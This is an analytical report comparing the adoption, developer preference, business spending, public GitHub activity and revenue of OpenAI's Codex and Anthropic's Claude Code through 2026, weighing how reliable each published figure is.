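The September total of 35 million does not show how many were developers. If the number of developers had stayed at 4 million since June, they would be about 11% of the total. If developers had kept an 80% share, there would be 28 million of them, or about 60% of the world's developers by the 47 million estimate that Techzine quoted. The second possibility is hard to believe, but the published total does not rule it out.

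The total also combines people who moved over from Codex with people using an agent for the first time. Suppose that in mid-July a programmer who already used the Codex app opens the ChatGPT desktop app, which now contains Codex. An accountant who has paid for ChatGPT for two years tries Work once, and a student signs up to OpenAI for the first time. All three are active users that week, but the programmer was already in June's count, the accountant is new to agents but not to OpenAI, and only the student is a new customer. According to 凤凰网, outsiders do not know how many users of each kind there were, or what someone had to do to count as active.

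At DevDay, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so agent users were only about 3% of that number. If another 1% of ChatGPT users tried Work each week, the number of agent users would rise by about 12 million, even if OpenAI won no customers from Anthropic. The Next Web notes that the July figure counts weekly users, not paying seats.

Relabelling explains only part of the July growth. According to 董, Altman said on 14 July that use of the two agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week. The number of users grew more slowly, so the average user must have been giving the agents more work, at least in the days after a new model and looser usage limits arrived.

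### June's growth claims

Sources gave different growth rates for Codex's rise to 5 million users in June, and each rate implies a different starting count. An increase of 400% means five times as many users, so Codex would have started from about 1 million. OpenAI also said the count had grown "more than 6x" since it launched the desktop app in February, which implies a start of about 0.83 million. Huxiu's starting figure of 0.6 million would mean more than eightfold growth, or about 730%. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) first gave 5x and then corrected it to 6x.

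Different starting dates could explain most of this, because the count grew so fast in February that a few days made a large difference. Altman told employees that Codex had grown by roughly 50% in one week, then said on X that users had grown by 60%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. At 50% a week, 0.83 million becomes 1 million in about three days. A count of 0.5 to 0.6 million on 1 January would also fit if it grew by about half that month.

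Some other claims are harder to reconcile. Fortune wrote that the number of users had more than tripled with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, rather than since 1 January. In that case, Codex had only about 0.53 million users when the model came out, and the number grew more than ninefold by June. Reuters reported in March that usage was up fivefold since the start of the year, which would put January at 0.4 million users if "usage" meant users, though it may have meant the amount of work. These are all company claims of "more than" some figure, and "more than 6x" would be true even if growth was ninefold. It is safe to conclude that weekly users grew between fivefold and tenfold in the first five months of the year, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

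### What OpenAI's usage study found

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about Codex's users. OpenAI presented the study on 25 June in *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Four of the six authors work at OpenAI, and the other two, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, are academics who worked on it as paid contractors. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was among those who reviewed the paper.

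The study compares three groups: individual users with personal plans, from free to Pro; organisational users with Business or Enterprise accounts; and OpenAI's own workforce, which has no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from. The researchers used automated classifiers, rather than reading people's messages, to label requests by task, type of user and difficulty. They mostly used samples. The comparison of tasks, for example, uses 4% of the individual and organisational users.

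Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. Huxiu's figure implies eightfold growth, but the researchers may have used a slightly different definition.

| Measure, mid-June 2026 | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex within 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
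| Codex's share of the output tokens from both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once during the week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill (a saved, reusable set of instructions) during the week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first row roughly matches OpenAI's public counts. Five million weekly Codex users are about 0.6% of the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI reported in February. Codex was growing quickly in June, but very few of OpenAI's customers had tried it.

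The second row looks so different because Codex users generate far more text than people who only chat. Suppose a company has ten engineers. Eight only use ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while two work entirely in Codex and generate 50,000 each. Codex's share is 20% for the average engineer, but about 93% of the company's total, so the share of total tokens makes Codex look more dominant. Johnston and colleagues report both measures for companies where they had good job-title data. The average engineer got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

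The study also found that people were asking for bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more without AI. By May 2026, 25.6% did. For jobs of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. A model estimated these times from the text of requests sent by 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The figures don't show whether Codex finished the jobs. Part of the increase may also come from people using Codex more, since someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one large one.

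The figures on running time are the most relevant to the Ona deal. On 11 June, the day of the announcement, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Recently, the 1% of employees who used it most averaged about 71 hours a day, a total that adds together the time of agents running in parallel. Outside OpenAI, daily totals were much lower, and the median user ran Codex only occasionally. Most people therefore had little use for an agent that runs overnight. The most likely buyers were a small group of very heavy users, plus companies that wanted Ona's controls for other reasons. But the study leaves out runs started by batch scripts, so it misses some of the unattended work that Ona's software was built for.

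In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, Constantin (2026) objected that every number came from the company that sells the product. Outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and OpenAI's staff are far from typical users. The study acknowledges that OpenAI is not representative. It also includes figures unfavorable to Codex, such as its tiny share of individual users, which makes it easier to trust than a list of milestones. Constantin also mentions 137-fold growth in use by non-developers. The study's chart of this growth starts in August 2025, when presumably very few non-developers used Codex, so the multiple gives little idea of how many did by June.

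The study covers only OpenAI's products, which is a larger limitation for comparing the two companies. An engineer who codes all day with Claude Code and asks ChatGPT one question appears in the study as someone who has not moved to agents.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude Code

Anthropic's clearest statement about user numbers came on 12 February 2026, when it said that weekly active Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January (Willison, 2026). It gave no starting number. The only absolute figure dates from around mid-2025, when Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, said that 115,000 developers were using Claude Code, according to PPC Land. The tool was then about four months old, and the figure is almost no guide to usage in 2026.

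In June, when OpenAI was advertising 5 million Codex users, Anthropic gave no number for Claude Code, and its draft registration statement was still confidential. The public version of 26 October contains no updated figure for active users, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a profile on a site that tracks coding agents.

Other figures for Claude Code do not show how many people used it. Anthropic published a usage study covering 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Code shows growing value and broad user adoption*. One person can start many sessions, and the study covered only a sample. 虎嗅网 cites a June finding by Anthropic that Claude Code users spent an average of about 20 hours a week with it. It also cites a report by The Information that the number of active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of the year at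 the more than 200 companies tracked by the firm Weave. This is good evidence of growth inside companies that had already bought the tool.

Download counts are a worse measure of users. Amplifying counts 603 million downloads of Claude Code since February 2025 from npm, a public registry of software packages. That is nearly 13 times the estimated number of developers in the world, so most downloads cannot be separate people. Weekly downloads also fell from about 13 million to 8 million in late April 2026, after Anthropic began recommending other ways to install the program. Amplifying attributes the drop to that change rather than to people leaving.

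Huxiu says that Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in the first quarter, less than 25% of Claude Code's number. The Codex figure cannot be true of the whole quarter, since OpenAI reported 1.6 million in February and 2 million in March. The ratio may have been right in January, but no figure from Anthropic supports it.

### What the two sets of numbers allow

The fairest available comparison covers the first weeks of 2026, when both companies measured growth in weekly users from about 1 January. Claude Code's weekly users doubled in six weeks, or about 12% a week. Codex's more than tripled in just over eight weeks, or at least 14% a week. Each company used its own definition of a weekly user and the periods differ by two weeks, but the rates are close. If Claude Code was well ahead in users at New Year, it was probably still well ahead in mid-February. After that, there is no total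 for Claude Code to compare with Codex's.

虎嗅网 suggests comparing the combined counts since July with those for Claude Code plus Cowork, and perhaps also Claude Tag, which Anthropic described as an evolution of Claude Code. Both sides would then include office workers, but Anthropic would have to publish the numbers, and anyone who used both products would have to be counted only once. The same article reports an outside firm's estimates that Claude Code's revenue grew 5.2% in four weeks while Codex's grew 20.8%.

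Both companies choose which numbers to publish. In *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026), Constellation Research thought OpenAI had released its June report to "reclaim some buzz" from Claude, especially Cowork. OpenAI can reach hundreds of millions of people through ChatGPT, so it benefits from publishing user counts. Anthropic sells mainly to companies and has more reason to publish revenue. Its silence about user numbers could mean that Claude Code has fewer users than Codex, or only that a smaller number of people who use it 20 hours a week would look unimpressive beside 35 million who may have opened an agent once.

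When Clubic wrote in June that OpenAI was trying to catch up, the public numbers could not show whether Codex was behind in users.

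## Which tool did developers and companies choose and pay for?

In June 2026, more professional programmers used Claude Code than Codex, and more American businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI. Claude Code probably also earned about twice as much as Codex. Anthropic was still ahead on all three measures in the latest figures. The evidence on use and business payments is fairly solid, but the revenue comparison is weaker because the published Codex figure is an outside firm's estimate.

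### What developers used and preferred

The most useful survey data come from JetBrains, a maker of code editors, which asked developers about Codex and Claude Code twice in 2026. JetBrains sells its own coding agents, but its editors also work with Claude and Codex, so it has little reason to favour either. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July. The January figures come from a smaller survey that JetBrains (2026) published in April.

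| Share of professional developers using the tool at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

Claude Code had six times as many users as Codex in January and about two and a half times as many by the summer. By that ratio, Codex is "rapidly catching up", as JetBrains describes it. But Claude Code gained more developers than Codex did, so its lead grew from 15 percentage points to 23.

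Codex's share was low in January mostly because few developers knew about it. Only 27% had heard of it then, compared with 65% by the summer. Among developers who had heard of it, the share using it at work rose from about one in nine to one in four, even though Claude Code was spreading faster.

In June, 31% of developers called Claude Code their most-used AI coding tool. In the United States, 47% of developers used it at work. These figures support Clubic's claim about professional use, for which Clubic gave no evidence.

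JetBrains set quotas for each region and weighted the answers, partly to correct for people who already knew its products. The survey leaves out programmers who use Codex only at home and the office workers who made up about a fifth of Codex's users in June. It understates how many people used Codex, but is a good guide to what programmers used in their jobs.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 1,100 developers and other workers in late April which tools they had used in the previous six months. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), gives 61% for GitHub Copilot, 51% for Claude Code, and 20% each for Codex and Cursor. These percentages are higher than JetBrains' partly because they include anyone who had used a tool even once in that period. They also probably cover only people who use agents, since just 59% of respondents used agents at work. If so, about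 30% of all respondents had used Claude Code and 12% had used Codex, which would fall between the results of JetBrains' two surveys.

A description of a chart on the same page gives different numbers for use over the past year: 41% for Copilot, 26% for Claude Code and 22% for Codex. Claude Code leads Codex by four points in these numbers and by 31 in the others. JetBrains' much larger survey is a better guide to the size of the gap.

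Stack Overflow's annual survey (2026) was larger, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries, though only about 14,400 people answered its question on attitudes to AI. In October, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) listed Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) as the "agents of choice", again probably among people who use agents. It did not mention Codex, which was presumably below 59%. Yet developers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about equally, and only slightly more wanted to keep using Anthropic's. Many developers were evidently using OpenAI's models outside Codex, for example in ChatGPT.

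Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey chose to take part, and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who now ask an agent instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest users of both Claude Code and Codex.

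The clearest evidence of which tool developers preferred comes from two surveys early in 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed its subscribers in January and February, and more than 900 answered. Its report, *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), concluded that Claude Code dominated tool use. When asked which tool they loved most, 46% of respondents chose Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% GitHub Copilot, according to a summary by COR Summit (2026). COR Summit also reports that Claude Code had the highest satisfaction of any tool in JetBrains' January survey, at 91%. The newsletter's subscribers are not typical developers, because people who follow a specialist newsletter tend to try new tools early. Both surveys took place before most of Codex's growth, so they cannot show which agent developers who had tried both preferred in June.

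The newsletter's results also varied by company size. According to COR Summit, 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code, but Copilot was the most common choice at companies with more than 10,000 employees, at 56%. It attributes Copilot's lead at large companies to slow purchasing and existing contracts with GitHub, which Microsoft owns. That supports Jason Andersen's view of the Ona deal, at least for the start of the year, because the big, cautious companies that Ona served were more likely to be using Microsoft's Copilot than Claude Code.

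None of these surveys asked about jobs that last for hours or days, the kind of work Techzine said Anthropic dominated inside companies. The nearest evidence is from Stack Overflow's April poll, in which 70% of the people who used several agents every day used Claude Code, but that group probably had fewer than 200 members. Of all respondents, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This agrees with OpenAI's own usage study, which suggested that few people needed an agent that runs overnight.

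### Which company did businesses pay?

Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers buy. Every month it publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI company. A business counts if it made any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). By October the data covered more than 85,000 businesses, all of them American.

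In May, Ramp reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business adoption for the first time. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) puts April adoption at 34.4% of businesses for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year while OpenAI's had barely changed, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

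Ramp counted customers rather than sales, so a business that buys one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends $1 million. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) took Ramp's count to mean that Anthropic "now sells more B2B AI than OpenAI", which the count doesn't show.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
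|---|---|---|
| April (old method) | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp changed its method before publishing the May figures to capture more spending by large companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that Anthropic gained 2.5 percentage points in a month and OpenAI lost 0.1. If Ramp calculated both changes with the new method, OpenAI was still ahead in April, by 39.6% to 38.5%, and Anthropic passed it in May. Either way, Anthropic was ahead when OpenAI agreed to buy Ona. The June figures are from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

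Kitson (2026) reported on 24 August, in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, that Ramp's data had shifted towards OpenAI. The shift did not last, at least in the number of paying businesses. In November, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) published figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* showing that Anthropic's lead was 2.9 points in June and 4.2 points in October.

Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some kind of AI, but the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of Ramp's businesses must therefore have paid both. That is nearly two thirds of those that paid Anthropic, so Anthropic often gains a customer without OpenAI losing one.

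Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and its figures leave out free use and subscriptions that employees buy for themselves. The figures also cover everything the two companies sell, so a law firm that pays for ten ChatGPT accounts counts as an OpenAI customer even if nobody there writes code. Still, Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so coding was probably the main reason for the largest bills.

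An undated survey by the venture capital firm a16z gives a different picture of larger companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of the respondents' spending at about 56%, and found that 44% of enterprises used Anthropic's models in production. It also cites data from Yipit on about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, with OpenAI at around 85% and Anthropic near 55%. The survey looks ahead to 2026, so it probably took place in late 2025 or very early in 2026, before Anthropic's fastest growth. That makes it poor evidence about June, but it shows that OpenAI was already selling to most large companies. OpenAI may have needed Ona more to expand those contracts than to win its first ones.

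The best evidence about coding agents specifically inside companies comes from a July article in The Information, whose headline gives the main finding: *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the article, many engineers did not want to switch from Claude Code even though it was becoming more expensive. At the software company Workato, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding use and Codex for 20%. Workato is only one company, but its split is not far from the one JetBrains found.

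### Agent-written code on GitHub

Some agents mark the code they produce, for example by signing each saved change, so their work on public GitHub projects can be counted. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports about 1.9 million pull requests marked by Claude Code and about 286,000 by Codex in the week of 23 November. An earlier edition (Amplifying, 2026) gives weekly counts for mid-August of 514,000 for Claude Code and between 135,000 and 155,000 for Codex.

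Codex was well ahead in September 2025, with 82,000 pull requests a week to Claude Code's 7,700. Both have grown since, but Claude Code has grown much faster.

The count greatly exaggerates Claude Code's lead, however. Claude Code signs its work by default. Codex does not, so Amplifying estimates the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens and misses almost everything that people do with Codex on their own computers, which was most of its use in June. If a developer fixes the double discount with Codex on a laptop, the change appears under the developer's name. With Claude Code, the same change would usually carry a mark. (Claude Code's count is not complete either, because some ways of merging a pull request remove its mark.)

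Another of Amplifying's tables instead puts Codex ahead, with 5.1 million pull requests since launch to Claude Code's 4.2 million. Claude Code's total is hard to reconcile with its 1.9 million in a single week. The 4.2 million covers only pull requests that Claude Code itself opened, and Amplifying calls it the softest figure in the table. The weekly figure probably also includes pull requests that people opened after Claude Code had done some of the work.

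The overall volume of Claude-marked work is more certain. On the day before Amplifying published, 17.5% of all new public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark, and in a separate sample of 1,990 recent pull requests the share was 16.9%. But these counts cover only public code, so they are weak evidence about the customers Ona was meant to attract, such as banks, whose repositories are private.

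The Codex figures are more useful as a rough check on the cloud service. Codex's weekly pull requests roughly doubled between August and late November, a period that included the launch of the new Codex Cloud. They then fell by 10% in the last four weeks, while Claude Code's rose by 19%. The launch may have helped, but it did not lead to steady growth in public projects.

### What Claude Code and Codex earned

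Most estimates of Claude Code's revenue are based on Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion. Annualised revenue scales up a short recent period to a full year. 虎嗅网 puts the figure at more than $6 billion for the end of March, more than $10 billion for the end of April and more than $14 billion for June.

These later figures appear to come from TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm. It extrapolates from Anthropic's February figure using its own data, so errors can build up. If it overestimated growth by 5% a month for six months, the correct figure for August would be about $11.3 billion, not its estimate of $15.1 billion.

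TickerTrends' estimates rise between fivefold and sixfold from February to June, which is plausible given independent data from Weave. At the companies Weave tracks, active users tripled while the cost per user more than doubled, according to 虎嗅网, so spending rose more than sixfold. Those companies may not be typical.

The widely repeated growth rate for August is less informative because it depends heavily on one week's estimate. TickerTrends put Claude Code at $14.38 billion on 13 July, $14.5 billion on 3 August and $15.12 billion on 10 August. Most of the 5.2% growth in those four weeks came in the last one. Measured a week earlier, four-week growth would have been 1.7%. Claude Code's growth had still clearly slowed since the spring.

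For Codex, TickerTrends had no official revenue figure to start from. It estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex, which gave $8.83 billion on 10 August. The assumption has a large effect on the result:

| Assumed share of OpenAI's business revenue | Estimated Codex revenue |
|---|---|
| 30% | $5.9 billion |
| 45% (TickerTrends) | $8.8 billion |
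| 60% | $11.8 billion |
| 77% | $15.1 billion, the same as Claude Code |

Codex would have to bring in more than three quarters of OpenAI's business revenue to match the Claude Code estimate. That seems unlikely, because many companies also pay for ChatGPT and direct access to OpenAI's models. But this method leaves out individuals who pay for ChatGPT partly to use Codex.

The fixed share also means that the 20.8% growth reported for Codex is growth in TickerTrends' estimate of all OpenAI's business revenue. If companies had bought many more ChatGPT accounts and used Codex as before, the Codex estimate would still have risen. The Codex estimate rose by about 49% from early July to 10 August. As expected with a fixed share, this is close to the growth of about 50% in OpenAI's business revenue that CNBC reported since the start of the quarter.

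The August growth rates of Codex and Claude Code probably did not continue. If they had, Codex would have overtaken Claude Code in about 16 weeks, near the end of November. Kharazian found that spending on tokens by businesses using Ramp grew by only 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October. OpenAI was still growing faster, but much too slowly to close a gap of that size in a few months.

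Amplifying's December edition does not help update the estimate because it apparently still uses the February revenue figure. It gives about $13 of annualised revenue per unit of Claude Code's visible output, which comes to roughly $2.5 billion for 188 million units.

### How much did the two companies earn in total?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion, according to 虎嗅网. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's was about $65 billion and OpenAI's most recently disclosed figure was more than $40 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by over $18 billion in June and July.

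Anthropic also led OpenAI in quarterly revenue. According to unpublished accounts obtained by The Wall Street Journal and cited by 虎嗅网, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion. It was the first quarter in which Anthropic's revenue was higher. Both companies were growing quickly, so their July run rates were well above their annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic's second quarter annualizes to about $46 billion, compared with a July run rate of $65 billion.

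Anthropic also counts some of the money customers pay for Claude through cloud providers as its own revenue, while OpenAI accounts for comparable sales differently. This makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it would under a common method. But it is hard to believe that the accounting difference explains the entire second-quarter lead, because it would have to be worth $4.9 billion, or 42% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

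Based on TickerTrends' August estimate, Claude Code would account for about 23% of Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue. 虎嗅网 says that most of the rest came from selling access to Claude's models, including to the makers of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic can therefore earn money from programmers who never open Claude Code, and OpenAI could win many programmers over to Codex and still be well behind in total revenue.

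### How one product can lead in users and another in revenue

Suppose Tool A has a million weekly users, of whom 100,000 pay $20 a month and the rest use it for free. It brings in $2 million a month. Tool B has 10,000 users, all programmers whose companies pay for the work the agent does. If the average monthly bill is $400 per programmer, Tool B brings in $4 million a month, twice as much as Tool A, with one hundredth of the users.

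Now suppose Tool A's owner adds it to a popular app and gains a million free users. Tool A's user count doubles, but its revenue doesn't rise until some of the new users pay. Meanwhile, programmers using Tool B start giving their agents longer jobs, and their bills rise by half. Tool B now brings in $6 million a month with no new users.

Real spending is even more uneven. In October, the top 1% of Ramp's businesses by AI spending paid a median of $10,200 per employee per month, 625 times the $16.32 paid by the median business. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, so a few hundred demanding customers can matter more than millions of occasional users. This is why a company with far more users might still buy a company like Ona, which had a few very large customers.

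Revenue also depends on price. In May, Kharazian (2026) wrote in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that Codex did the same tasks for less money and that switching costs were very low. For example, if a job costs $10 with Claude Code and $6 with Codex, and companies split their jobs equally between them, Anthropic gets 62.5% of the money for half the work. Some of Claude Code's lead in revenue may therefore reflect higher prices rather than more use, and those prices also give customers a reason to leave.

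### Who led in June, and who leads now?

| Measure | Around June 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Use at work | Claude Code, 39% to Codex's 16% (JetBrains, May–July) | Claude Code, named the top agent by Stack Overflow in October |
| Preference | Claude Code in January and February, before most of Codex's growth | Anthropic's models, slightly, in October |
| Businesses paying | Anthropic, 42.4% to 39.5% (Ramp, June) | Anthropic, 44.8% to 40.6% (October) |
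| Marked pull requests on public GitHub | Claude Code, 514,000 to about 145,000 a week (mid-August) | Claude Code, 1.9 million to 286,000 (23 November) |
| Revenue from the coding agent | Claude Code, about 2.4 times Codex (early July, estimated) | Claude Code, about 1.7 times Codex (10 August, estimated) |
| Company revenue | Anthropic, $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion (second quarter) | Anthropic, about $65 billion to over $40 billion annualised (end of July) |

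Anthropic's lead among Ramp's businesses grew between June and the autumn. Its lead in coding revenue seems to have narrowed over the summer, although this depends on TickerTrends' assumption about Codex. The revenue figures are the oldest in the table, so OpenAI may have narrowed the gap since. But at October's growth rates among Ramp's businesses, OpenAI would take about two and a half years to close a gap as large as July's.

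## What moved users between Codex and Claude Code in 2026?

Codex gained users in 2026 because OpenAI improved its coding models, made its usage limits more generous and, in July, put Codex inside the ChatGPT desktop app. Faults in Claude Code and a shortage of computing capacity at Anthropic probably helped. The Ona deal closed on 10 August, too late to explain Codex's rise to 10 million users in July.

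No public data tracks individual users as they switch between the two tools, so most of the evidence is about timing. Many developers also have both tools, so "moving" may only mean using Codex for one task and returning to Claude Code the next day.

### February's models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that the model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64.0% for its predecessor. Terminal-Bench tests whether agents can complete programming and system administration tasks in a terminal, such as training a small text classifier to a required accuracy.

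Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran both new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, in Terminus 2, a harness that neither company makes. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.05% (57 of 89 tasks) and Opus 4.6 at 58.43% (52 tasks), with one scored attempt per task. A five-task lead could be luck. The models differed much more in cost, with GPT-5.3-Codex at 35 cents per task and Opus 4.6 at $1.14.

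OpenAI reported a score of 77.3% for its model, 13 points higher than Vals AI measured. OpenAI used a very high reasoning effort and presumably a different harness, so its score is weak evidence of how the model compared with Claude.

Huxiu treats the new model and the desktop app released three days before it as the turning point for Codex, after weekly users fell in January. OpenAI also bought a 60-second Super Bowl advertisement for Codex. The number of users had more than tripled by the end of February, but the changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The app and the lower cost seem more likely causes than the test scores, because few people would have noticed five extra tasks out of 89.

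### Claude Code's faults in March and April

In March and April, many Claude Code users complained that the tool had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes the company had made.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. Users could raise the setting again, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

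A bug introduced on 26 March was worse for long jobs. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, including its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. If a developer took a break of that length while Claude was fixing the double discount, the conversation would still show that Claude chose a narrow edit, but not that it did so to protect the gift vouchers. Claude might then tidy up the edit and break the vouchers again.

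The bug also used up people's allowances faster. Deleting the reasoning kept changing the prompt, so the server could reuse less of its earlier computation. Anthropic believes this is why users reported reaching their limits unusually fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

Six days later, Anthropic released an instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 then both scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

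Users were also angry about how long Anthropic took to admit these problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

It is hard to say how much worse Claude Code became. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, while Anthropic's test showed a 3% drop. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with around 30% for OpenAI's models. Two older Claude models had rates of 50% and 51%, so this result counts against Claude but isn't evidence of a decline.

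The timing of Codex's growth is consistent with frustrated Claude users trying it. Codex grew from 3 million to 4 million weekly users in two weeks of April, then took about six weeks to gain the next million after Anthropic's fixes. But on 16 April OpenAI also gave Codex a built-in browser, more than 90 plugins and the ability to operate a computer in the background. It had also reset everyone's usage limits to celebrate reaching 3 million users, according to *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026).

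A better model doesn't explain the April surge. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the day Anthropic published its explanation, and Codex grew more slowly afterwards.

Anthropic's sales show no sign that users left in large numbers. Claude Code's estimated revenue grew by more than half in April, and more American businesses were paying Anthropic in May than in April. The people who cancelled were probably a small, vocal group, and others may have added Codex without giving up Claude.

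### Anthropic's capacity and its rules for other companies' tools

Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and it had introduced usage caps for those hours. It also tested removing Claude Code from its $20 Pro plan for about 2% of new sign-ups.

In early April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans in other companies' agent software, starting with OpenClaw. A subscriber who asks Claude a few questions a day pays the same flat rate as one whose agent runs all night, but the agent costs Anthropic far more. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth one month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw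 for Claude subscribers*.

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* currently prohibits outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or sending requests through their users' subscriptions. A platform may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code if each user signs in and pays Anthropic or a cloud provider directly. So a service like Ona could in principle still offer Claude Code in its environments, but it could not run its own agent on its customers' $20 plans.

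The April change gave OpenClaw users a reason to try another company's models. People who used Claude Code itself lost nothing, so the change probably explains little of Codex's growth.

### Was Codex behind on coding tests in June?

Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis tried GPT-5.5 in April and judged that OpenAI had returned to the frontier. They also wrote that OpenAI's coding models had not been world class on most measures for the previous six months. This assessment is less favorable to GPT-5.3-Codex than the Vals AI result.

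By the time of the Ona deal, Codex was level with Claude Code or slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench, the most widely quoted test. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in a run dated 1 May. Claude Code's best result before the deal was 78.9%, with Opus 4.8. It reached 83.1% on 17 June, with the newly released Claude Fable 5. Codex was not behind on this measure when Clubic wrote on 12 June that OpenAI was trying to catch up.

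The harness can matter more than the model, though. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores only 78.2% in Terminus 2. R&D World (2026) gives two more scores for that model on the same test, 88.0% from OpenAI and about 81% from Anthropic, which used a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. These four results for one model span almost ten points, while Codex and Claude Code were 0.3 points apart in June, so either company could find a setup in which it was winning.

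### Why a usage limit works as a price

A $20 monthly plan costs the same in a busy month as in a quiet one, so the usage limit determines how much work the $20 can buy. If the plan covers 100 small fixes a month, a developer who uses the full allowance pays 20 cents per fix.

| Change to the plan | Fixes per month | Cost per fix for someone who uses them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 cents |
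| Each fix uses less of the allowance, which goes 10% further | 110 | 18.2 cents |
| One free reset, just after a week's allowance has run out | 125 | 16 cents |
| Weekly limit 50% higher | 150 | 13.3 cents |

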